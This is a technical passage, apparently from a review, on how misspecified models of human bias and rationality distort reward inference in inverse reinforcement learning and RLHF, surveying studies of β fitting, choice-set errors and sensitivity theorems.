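Fitting β helped less when the simulated people had systematic biases. It improved the results for short-sighted people and for people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, although knowing the actual bias often worked much better. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Noisy rationality reproduced the behavior of extremely short-sighted people almost perfectly, but it did so about equally well with every reward function, so the close fit was little help in inferring what they wanted.

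Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each reward function, they fitted β to the feedback on the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample was small, and calibrating this way assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

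### Learning how a person plans

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can misread what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

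Shah and colleagues tried to avoid naming any bias by training a neural network to plan as the person does. The network took a maze and a reward function and returned a policy. They tried two versions, both of which assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar mazes:

- **With some known rewards.** The observer knew the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes. It trained the network on these, then kept the network fixed and inferred the rewards in the other 1,000.
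- **With no known rewards.** The observer assumed that the person was close to optimal. It first trained the network on simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

The simulated demonstrators were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The last two misjudged how likely their moves were to work as intended. Each type came with and without random noise in its choices. The score was the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging the published scores over the six types gives:

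| Behavioral model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal planners | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained on noisily rational planners | 75 | 85 |
| Network trained on the person, some known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network trained on the person, no known rewards | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planning, assuming a near-optimal person | 96 | 48 |

Training the network on the person was more reliable than assuming either standard model. But for an optimal demonstrator, exact planning scored 98.1%, while Shah and colleagues report 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learned versions. In their full results, however, the second version scored 88.5%, and 86.2% was the score of a variant that alternated between training the network and the rewards. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

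The table supports this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. Exact planning did best for them, even though it ignored their biases. When demonstrators were noisy, it did far worse than the learned versions, probably because it treated random slips as deliberate choices. The study did not test exact planning with a fitted β, which would be the natural alternative to the learned versions.

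### Why good prediction is not enough

Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the network and the rewards together without first training the network on optimal planners. When the demonstrator was optimal, this version predicted 72% of actions in new mazes, more than any other method, but acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Exact planning predicted 26% of actions, partly because several actions are often equally good, yet earned 98%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for this kind of failure, in which a wrong reward function and a wrong planner together predict behavior well.

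Since then, researchers have built much better predictors of human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people left out of the training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models, and it did better in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in some experiments unlike those it was trained on.

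Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur was worse at producing human-like behavior on its own. In one task, one of two options pays off more often until the payoffs secretly switch halfway through. People soon change to the better option, but in some runs Centaur never did. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own in another task, which involved exploring two options, and reported that it behaved like people. People explore more in that task when they have more choices left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not.

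A model can predict a person's choices well without any account of what the person wants. Suppose someone picks the first option 55 times, notices that the rewards have switched, and picks the second option 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, although it contains nothing about rewards. If we used the same model to generate choices, it would never switch options.

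Centaur is far more sophisticated, and later models may well behave more like people. But even with a perfect predictor, the observer would not know which choices were mistakes, as in Christiano's example of the chess novice.

Such predictors can still help in building explicit models. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers refined an interpretable model of a task until it predicted nearly as well as Centaur. An observer could use the same comparison to see how much predictable behavior a model of someone's limits fails to explain. The observer would still have to decide whether that behavior reflects something the person wants or another limit.

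### Ratings of AI answers

Developers of AI assistants often ask people which of two answers is better. They fit a reward function to these ratings and train the assistant to give answers that score highly. The usual model of the rater is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}$$

This is noisy rationality with two options, usually with the same β for every rating.

A natural improvement is to give each rater their own β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this without test questions whose answers are known. If one rater prefers A to B 88% of the time and another 62% of the time, and both want the same thing, the first rater's β is about four times the second's. The ratings don't determine the overall scale of the β values, so the paper fixes it by convention. The method outperformed simpler ones and worked well even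 when many raters clicked at random.

They also allow β to be negative, for raters who reliably pick the worse answer. This can make a saboteur's ratings useful, but someone with the opposite taste would give the same ratings. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows that reversing the sign of all the rewards and of every rater's β fits the ratings equally well. The starting values of the rewards determine which of the two solutions that paper's method finds.

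Some answers may also be harder to judge than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both how good each answer is and how much judgments of it vary. Asking whether each answer meets two fixed standards can determine both. Suppose judgments of an answer follow a bell curve, and it meets a standard of 0 in 84% of them and a standard of 1 in 50%. Their mean and standard deviation must then both be 1.

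### Giving less weight to biased ratings

Even careful raters can share a bias. In one experiment, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every bank teller active in the movement is also a bank teller. If most raters make the same mistake, collecting more ratings won't correct it.

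Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May, adjust β for each rating. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias, and the method then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k is how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a rating with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. When the two answers start with equal rewards, the first rating has about 20 times as much influence as the second, so it can outweigh three biased ratings. A fixed β cannot do this, because it changes the influence of all ratings equally. The judge looks at the answer the rater chose as well as the question, so raters who avoid the trap keep their influence.

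Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 different biases. They simulated the ratings and used them to train a language model that had given the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time beforehand. The table shows how often it did so afterwards:

| Biased ratings for each unbiased one | Fixed β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
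| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, a three-to-one majority of biased ratings was enough to make unbiased answers almost disappear, because training favored whichever answer scored higher. Adjusting β prevented this without significantly reducing the model's score on a separate truthfulness test.

The result depended heavily on how often the AI judge recognized the bias. For biases it recognized more than 85% of the time, the adjusted method gave the unbiased answer at least 80 percentage points more often than the fixed one. For those it recognized less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. So the method mostly replaces the raters' judgment with the AI judge's where the two disagree. This is sensible for questions with a right answer, like the one about Linda, but for matters of taste it could discard what people want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

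### Combining different kinds of feedback

Ratings can also be combined with other evidence. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, scores on a five-point scale and decisions to stop a robot. Each kind of feedback has its own behavioral model. In the model of stopping, for example, a person becomes more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes add up. The observer multiplies the likelihoods, so nobody has to set by hand how much a demonstration counts relative to a comparison.

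In simulations in three mazes, policies trained on the combined feedback scored 95 to 100, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is near-optimal. Policies trained on a single kind of feedback scored between 41 and 95. But the combined method had more data. With the same total number of responses, it matched the best single kind in one maze (both scored 62) and did worse in the other two (53 against 70, and 46 against 75).

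Having several kinds of feedback protected against some wrong assumptions. When Baur and colleagues greatly overestimated β for comparisons, the combined method still scored at least 90 in two of the mazes. When they overestimated β for demonstrations by a factor of 100, its scores fell from 100 to 38 and 50. Each maze had only one demonstration, but it contained many choices, and the observer treated every one as almost certainly right. A careless demonstration could therefore outweigh much of the other evidence, just as the slip outweighed the nine good choices.

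### Keeping every reward function that could be right

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without β. The observer instead declares how much reward each demonstrator could be losing compared with the best policy. For demonstrator k with policy π_k, call this limit ε_k. The observer then keeps every reward function R that satisfies

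$$\text{Regret}(\pi_k, R) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set, and the true reward function stays in it as long as none of the limits is too low. But the set may still contain useless reward functions, such as one that gives everything the same value. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward function that maximizes the average margin by which the demonstrators outperform a policy known to be worse.

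Suppose three people walk the same route, which has three shortcuts that each save 10 minutes. Each person knows a different shortcut, so each loses 20 minutes compared with the best route. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and pools their choices sees each shortcut taken only a third of the time, and concludes that people dislike shortcuts. With the new method, the observer assumes that each person loses at most 20 minutes, so the two shortcuts a person misses can save at most 20 minutes together. The observer then picks the values that maximize these people's advantage over someone who never takes a shortcut, which gives 10 minutes for each shortcut. The best route under these values uses all three shortcuts and is faster than any route the three people took.

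The result depends on the comparison policy. Someone who took each shortcut half the time would save 15 minutes on average, more than the 10 that each demonstrator saves. If the observer wrongly assumed that this policy was worse than the demonstrators', they would conclude that people dislike shortcuts.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how much reward the truly best policy appeared to lose under the inferred reward function. This loss should be zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, it fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a language model to score arithmetic answers, using between one and five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. With all five demonstrators,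 the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Averaged over the numbers of demonstrators, it did so 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method.

The observer still has to know how much the demonstrators might be losing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits on this loss and tightening them while checking the results on separate data. In the walking example, a limit of 40 minutes would double the inferred value of each shortcut to 20 minutes. A limit of 10 minutes would halve it to 5 and exclude the true reward function.

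## How a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred goals

As the example of the three walkers shows, a wrong assumption about how far people fall short of the best route changes the rewards that the observer infers. This can happen with any behavioral model. The observer looks for rewards that reproduce the behavior, and so has to attribute to the person's wants whatever the model doesn't attribute to their limitations. This is why an observer who ignores unsteady muscles interprets a reach that stops short as a sign that the person dislikes effort.

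Skalse and Abate put this in one equation. Let g be the way the person really turns wants into behavior, f the observer's behavioral model, and R the true reward function. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R̂ that satisfies

$$f(\hat{R}) = g(R)$$

If f and g differ, R̂ has to make up the difference.

### An impatient person who seems not to care

Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of θ after three steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward has a present value of θ × 0.5³, or θ/8, so the person takes the 1 whenever θ is below 8. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 expects the person to wait if 0.729θ is more than 1, so when the person takes the 1, the observer concludes that θ is below 1.37. If θ is 5, the observer has underestimated it by a factor of more than three.

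More data makes the observer more confident in this error. If the choices are noisy, with β = 1, the person takes the 1 about 59% of the time, and the observer infers that θ is 0.86. The sampling error of this estimate is typically about 0.28 after 100 choices and 0.03 after 10,000. The model also predicts the 59% exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. If an assistant using this estimate could deliver either reward immediately, it would choose the 1, although the person would then much prefer the 5.

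Even varying the delay may not expose the mistake. If the delay is only two steps, a θ of 5 has a present value of 1.25, so a person who never slips waits. The observer concludes that 0.81θ is more than 1, which puts θ above 1.23. Combined with the earlier choice, this places θ between 1.23 and 1.37, a range that is also consistent with the person waiting for one step. The observer's estimate is now precise and fits all the data, but it is still far below the true value of 5.

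Noise in the person's choices would eventually help reveal that the model is wrong. If the person's β is 1, an observer who also fits β can match the choices at two and three steps exactly by inferring a β of 6 and a θ of 1.29. But the observer would then predict that the person waits one step 72% of the time, when the actual rate is 82%.

Under the maximum causal entropy model, some reward function fits almost any policy, so a perfect fit proves little about what a person wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if people don't choose the way the model assumes, this reward function may not be theirs.

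Assuming too short a horizon can sometimes be useful, though. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who sees only a few choices by an optimal expert and uses the same assumed discount factor to infer the rewards and then to act on them. They proved an upper limit on the resulting loss, which is the sum of two parts. The first comes from fitting the rewards to too little data, and it grows with the assumed discount factor because a longer horizon allows more possible policies. The second comes from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it disappears when the assumed factor is correct. Lowering the assumed factor from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the multiplier on the first part from 100 to 25, which can outweigh the extra error in the second. The limit applies to how well the observer acts with scarce data, so it doesn't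 show that the inferred rewards are closer to what the expert wants.

The observer could instead fit the discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but plan over different horizons. It warns, however, that simple extensions of existing methods can assign the same discount factor to several of these experts.

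### Options, information and plans that the observer misreads

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes several other mistakes. One is to assume that a person could have done something that was impossible for them. If someone always takes the stairs because the elevator needs a key they don't have, an observer who doesn't know about the key may infer that they strongly dislike elevators.

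It can also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of the pilot's values. No amount of video would correct this, because the pilot's thoughts aren't in the recording.

Missing information causes similar errors. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may appear to have wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting their password may appear to want to reset it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that an observer can still infer a person's goal when that person has false beliefs. It simulates two people who share a goal for a robot, but only one of them believes that the robot can move through walls. Each person compares short stretches of the robot's movement, scoring each stretch by the reward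 along the way plus the value they expect from where it ends. The observer infers that expected value separately, so the false belief can change it without changing the inferred reward. The method recovered the same reward function from both people, but it relied on people choosing by exactly this rule.

Long-term plans are especially easy to misread. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's simulations, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. The work lowers her utility by 1, and the reward for finishing shrinks very slightly each day. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. After six days, an observer who assumed noisy rationality with an unknown amount of noise was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished, the observer's estimate of the task's value returned almost to where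 it had started, because only very noisy choices could explain the whole sequence. An observer who also considered hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, while one who understands the plan but gets the details of two days wrong predicts only 98%. Choosing the model that predicts best would select the wrong goal, and if a shortcut to the real goal opened up, that model would wrongly predict that the person carries on with the task. The available data often make this worse by omitting the outcome. For example, a website may record that a student reads course notes every evening, but not that the student passes the exam.

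The right explanation of a person's behavior may not be the one that predicts best. Steinhardt and Evans point to a case from language modeling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet language models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better than models built on it. They accept that it is still reasonable to expect the right explanation to eventually predict better than the wrong one, because it also predicts details such as which notes the student reads.

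Their last example is Bob, who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts what he would do in a wide range of real and hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes. More varied data can correct many of the errors above, but not this one, because Bob would behave the same way whether he values smoking or is only in denial.

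### Wrong assumptions about the person's options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it, although a cheaper, larger pack is on the same shelf. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

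Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the observer's list leaves out options the person had, adds options the person didn't have, or does both. They also sorted them by whether the best option, among those on the observer's list and those the person actually had, was available to the person. They ignored cases where the person picks something that isn't on the observer's list, because the observer would then know the list is wrong and could fall back on a safe policy.

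They tested the five remaining classes on four grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from their own list, and the observer interpreted it using a different list. Regret here is the reward lost by acting on the resulting belief instead of the belief the correct list would have produced. It is negative if the error helps.

| Best option available to the person? | The observer's list | Average regret |
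|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds unreal options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds unreal options | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class because the error often didn't change which route the observer thought was best. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very large regret, up to 24.7.

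A small example shows how these failures happen. Suppose a person dislikes traffic noise, but the quieter streets are closed, so they must walk home past either 5 or 6 noisy blocks. They choose 5. The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the person likes or dislikes noise, by 1 unit of utility per block, and assumes the person is noisily rational with β = 1.

| Noisy blocks on the routes the observer lists | Conclusion |
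|---|---|
| 5, 6 (correct) | 2.7 to 1 that the person dislikes noise |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 20 to 1 that the person likes noise |
| 1, 2, 5 | 71 to 1 that the person likes noise |

In the last row, the person seems to have picked the worst route available, so the observer wrongly infers that the person likes noise. Listing the route with 6 noisy blocks weakens this conclusion, because someone who loved noise would have taken that one.

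Freedman and colleagues also proved that some errors are harmless on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and the observer is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the second for the first. If one mistake does harm, the reverse mistake does exactly as much good, so the expected regret is zero. This explains the matching figures in the first two rows of the table. Real errors are probably less balanced, because an observer looking at a map or a shelf will more often list things the person overlooked than omit things the person considered.

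The results for confidence are harder to interpret. Freedman and colleagues report that leaving out options tended to make the observer overconfident and adding them tended to make it underconfident. Simple cases suggest the opposite. For example, if the observer thinks the shopper had only one pack to choose from, the purchase is no evidence of what the shopper wants. The direction may depend on the routes in their grids, or the reported sign may be reversed.

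They suggest that observers should err toward long lists, which make the worst class of error less likely. That seems sensible, but it would not have helped in the peanuts example, where the observer's list was already too long. They also tested a more natural bias, in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal, and so walked through lava that a route stopping elsewhere would have avoided. The observer assumed that the person had considered and rejected that route, and had a regret of 0.666.

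Other errors are also asymmetric. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Milli and Dragan found that mistaking people who are simply doing a task for people who are trying to teach the observer always did more harm than the reverse. An observer who is unsure should therefore assume that nobody is trying to teach.

### Writing biases as changes to one equation

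To compare many biases in the same way, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The value of a state is the value of its best action, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads. A computer can find these values by applying the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Each bias alters one part of the equation:

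| Bias | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | An average weighted by $e^{\beta x}$, where x is an action's value, replaces the maximum | Worse actions also count |
| Optimism | Each probability is multiplied by $e^{\omega (r + \gamma V)}$ and rescaled | Good outcomes seem more likely |
| Short planning | The computer applies the equation only h times | Rewards more than h steps away don't count |

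For example, if a bet pays 2 or nothing with equal probability, an optimist with ω = 1 believes the chance of winning is 88%. A negative ω describes a pessimist. Chan and colleagues studied eight biases in all, including loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment.

They used three kinds of task:

- **Random environments.** There were 20 of these, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried rewards with four possible values each, which makes 64 possible reward functions.
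- **A gridworld.** The person crossed slippery ice with holes in it to reach one of two rewards.
- **Driving.** The driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed.

Most of the results use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. With four equally likely reward functions, an observer who ignores the behavior gives the true one a probability of 25%, for a log loss of 1.39. An observer who is misled into giving it only 1% has a log loss of 4.61, so inferring goals from behavior can be worse than ignoring the behavior.

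### When inference does worse than ignoring the behavior

Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as noisily rational, with β = 10. The inferences were far worse than with the correct bias, and could be worse than keeping the prior. In one gridworld example, a person who looked no more than four steps ahead went to the reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top was farther away than that. The observer concluded that the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one, since a noisily rational person would not otherwise have gone there.

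Even an imperfect model of the person's bias could help the observer. Assuming the right bias with the wrong strength often gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and a low discount factor, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

However, fixing β at 10 is a strong assumption, because it implies that mistakes are rare. Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting β improved inferences about short-sighted people, though often less than modeling the bias did. A lower β would make the observer less confident in a wrong conclusion, so part of the damage Chan and colleagues measured may come from overconfidence rather than from failing to model the bias.

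Changing β does not help when most of the evidence is misleading. When three quarters of the simulated ratings were biased, Horter and colleagues found that unbiased answers almost disappeared at every fixed β they tried between 0.1 and 1. Learning from the feedback was again worse than ignoring it.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect rationality

Chan and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that when the observer knew the bias exactly, biased people were often easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion made inference easier at some strength, but the same biases made it harder at other strengths, especially extreme ones.

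The driving task shows why. The table gives the results for drivers who planned different numbers of steps ahead, when the observer knew that number:

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Reduction from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

At a horizon of 7, drivers merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing. At horizons of 3 and 5, drivers who cared a lot about speed swerved off the road to overtake, while the others merged. A log loss of 0.690 means the observer gave the true weight a probability of about 50%, up from 25%.

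Mutual information measures this effect. It is the expected information gain from learning the person's whole policy:

$$I(R; \pi) = H(R) - H(R \mid \pi)$$

H again measures the observer's uncertainty. If everyone behaves the same way whatever they want, the two terms are equal and the observer learns nothing from the policy about what they want. A bias helps the observer if it makes people with different wants behave differently.

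Noisy choice is the simplest case. Suppose A is worth either 1 or 2, and B is worth 0. A perfectly rational person always picks A, so the observer never learns which value is right. With β = 1, a noisily rational person picks A 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2. Because the two policies differ, the observer can learn A's value from enough choices. Chan and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of possible values. Their result concerns the whole policy, though, and a single choice provides only about 0.03 of the 1 bit the observer needs.

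In the gridworld, a rational person always took the long way around a hole to a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. A person who planned five steps ahead went for the nearer reward if it was worth 1, so their behavior revealed its value.

All the people in these experiments were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, experimenters cannot assign biases to real people and have no independent record of what those people want. The driving result comes from a single traffic situation. Each step was a tenth of a second, so even the driver with the longest horizon planned less than a second ahead. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality, but learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model.

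Work on other kinds of decisions supports the idea that varied behavior is informative. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who treats patients for a heart attack whenever its probability is above some threshold c. If c is 0.2, the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. When test results are conclusive, every doctor makes the same decisions, so an observer can infer c only from decisions about borderline patients. Under certain conditions, the observer can infer the exact value of c even if the doctor ignores some of the evidence and the observer doesn't know which evidence.

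Mistakes can also show how much better one option is than another. If the best racing driver takes line A through a corner, the observer learns only that A is at least as good as line B. If a weaker driver takes line B, and the observer knows that this driver does at most 1 unit worse than the best driver, then A can be at most 1 unit better than B. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) proved that observing weaker experts can greatly shrink the set of possible reward functions, if they behave differently from the best expert and are nearly as good. But the observer needs more data to estimate the smaller set.

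### When the observer does not know the bias

An observer has to know the person's bias, at least roughly, to benefit from either of Chan and colleagues' findings. In *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues ask whether an observer could discover the bias by watching.

In their setting, a person repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results, and doesn't know how often each option succeeds. Suppose two restaurants serve a good meal 80% and 60% of the time, but the person appreciates only half of the good meals, so the restaurants seem good to them 40% and 30% of the time. An unbiased person in a town where the restaurants really do serve a good meal only 40% and 30% of the time would choose between them with exactly the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues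 proved that no method based on the choices alone can tell these two people apart better than guessing. An observer who knew the real quality of the restaurants would not have this problem.

Biechy and colleagues found a way to detect confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict what they already believe. The observer makes a person's favored option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives it up, while a person with a strong enough bias and enough initial confidence explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues give a formula for how many failures are enough to tell the two apart at a chosen error rate. The test can be useless for the diner who misses half of the good meals, because that person recognizes bad meals as well as anyone. It also requires an assistant to make an option someone likes fail on purpose, which they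 consider a drawback. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

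## How accurate the model must be: what the theorems say

No observer will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about the person's goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) conclude in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that inferences improve as models improve, at least under reasonable assumptions. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. The theorems are compatible because the two groups measure errors differently and consider different sets of reward functions.

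### A small mistake in exactly the wrong place

Hong and colleagues represent a reward function as a list of numbers θ, such as the weights on speed and safety. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely under a model of the person. The error in the rewards is the squared distance between this θ and the true one. The error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the person's choices, where p is the real probability of a choice and q is its probability under the model. The divergence is zero when the model gives every choice its real probability.

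Their first theorem is a pessimistic result about tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to reach. For any recorded data and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whose policy differs from the model by less than that limit, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end they prefer. Suppose θ is close to 0, but people with such a θ are oddly attracted to a tiny interval next to 1. The interval can be so narrow that they almost never pick a point in it, so their policy hardly differs from the noisily rational one the observer assumes. If the observer sees only one pick and it falls in that interval, the observer will wrongly infer that θ is close to 1.

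This quirk must match the recorded data exactly, and a person who had it would rarely produce such data. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the case unlikely in practice.

### A guarantee for smoother behavior

To rule out such cases, Hong and colleagues assume that both the real policy and the model are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downward everywhere with a curvature of at least c, so it can have only one peak. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla.

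Under this assumption, they prove that

$$E\left[\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{(average divergence between the real and assumed policies)}$$

The average covers the situations that the person actually gets into. With unlimited data, a short argument shows why the limit holds:

1. Under the assumed model, the true θ fits the data worse than a perfect model would. The difference in fit is exactly the divergence.
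2. The observer's θ fits at least as well as the true one, but no better than a perfect model. The observer's θ and the true θ therefore differ in fit by at most the divergence.
3. Because the curve bends by at least c, moving a distance d away from the best-fitting θ worsens the fit by at least cd²/2.
4. So cd²/2 is at most the divergence, which gives the formula.

The theorem leaves out sampling error, since it assumes that the correct model would recover the true θ from the same data.

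Log-concavity can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up from the center is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing the person move up is then evidence for both ranges. If the rest of the data only slightly favors one of them, a small mistake in the model could lead the observer to infer the other.

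Taken literally, the condition also fails in any situation where θ doesn't affect what the person does, such as when they are stuck in a pit. This is less serious, because the argument above only needs the curve to bend enough on average over the recorded situations.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The size of c depends on which reward functions the observer considers. Suppose a person values A by 2 units more than B and picks it 80% of the time. A noisy-rationality model with β = 1 predicts 88%, so the divergence is 0.027. An observer who uses this model infers from the 80% that the difference is 1.39 units, which is 0.61 too low.

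For two options, the curvature is β² times the product of their probabilities, which is smallest where the preference is strongest. If the observer only considers differences of up to 2 units, c is 0.105 and the theorem bounds the error at 0.71, close to the actual error. If the observer considers differences of up to 5 units, c falls to 0.0066 and the bound rises to 2.8, larger than the preference itself. With no limit on the differences, c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

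Hong and colleagues also work out how large the divergence can be when a person has wrong beliefs about what their actions do:

$$\text{divergence} \;\le\; \frac{2\,\lvert A\rvert\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P$$

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. Δ_P is the sum of the differences between the probabilities that the person and the observer give to each outcome of an action, taken for the action where that sum is largest. With two actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 4/0.0001, or 40,000.

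Suppose the person thinks an action works 99% of the time and the observer assumes 98%. Then Δ_P is 0.02 and the limit is 800. But with these rewards, no two actions can differ in value by more than about 200, so the divergence can't exceed about 200. The limit is only informative if Δ_P is below 0.005. For an action with two outcomes, that means the person's and observer's probabilities must differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The observer then still has to multiply by 2/c. The formula is similar for a wrong discount factor. If the person uses 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99, the limit is 200, which again rules out nothing.

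These formulas describe the worst that could happen, so the real errors may be far smaller. To find out, Hong and colleagues ran simulations.

### Grids, lunar landings and ten people

Their first tests used three small grids. The person could walk past lava to a goal worth 3, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, and it considered 64 possible values between 1 and 4.

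Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray and headed for the goal too readily. Others were too impatient and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, small differences between the real and assumed policies led to small errors in the goal's value, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the differences.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. In one test, the simulated pilots were wrong about how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways. In another, they were still learning to fly.

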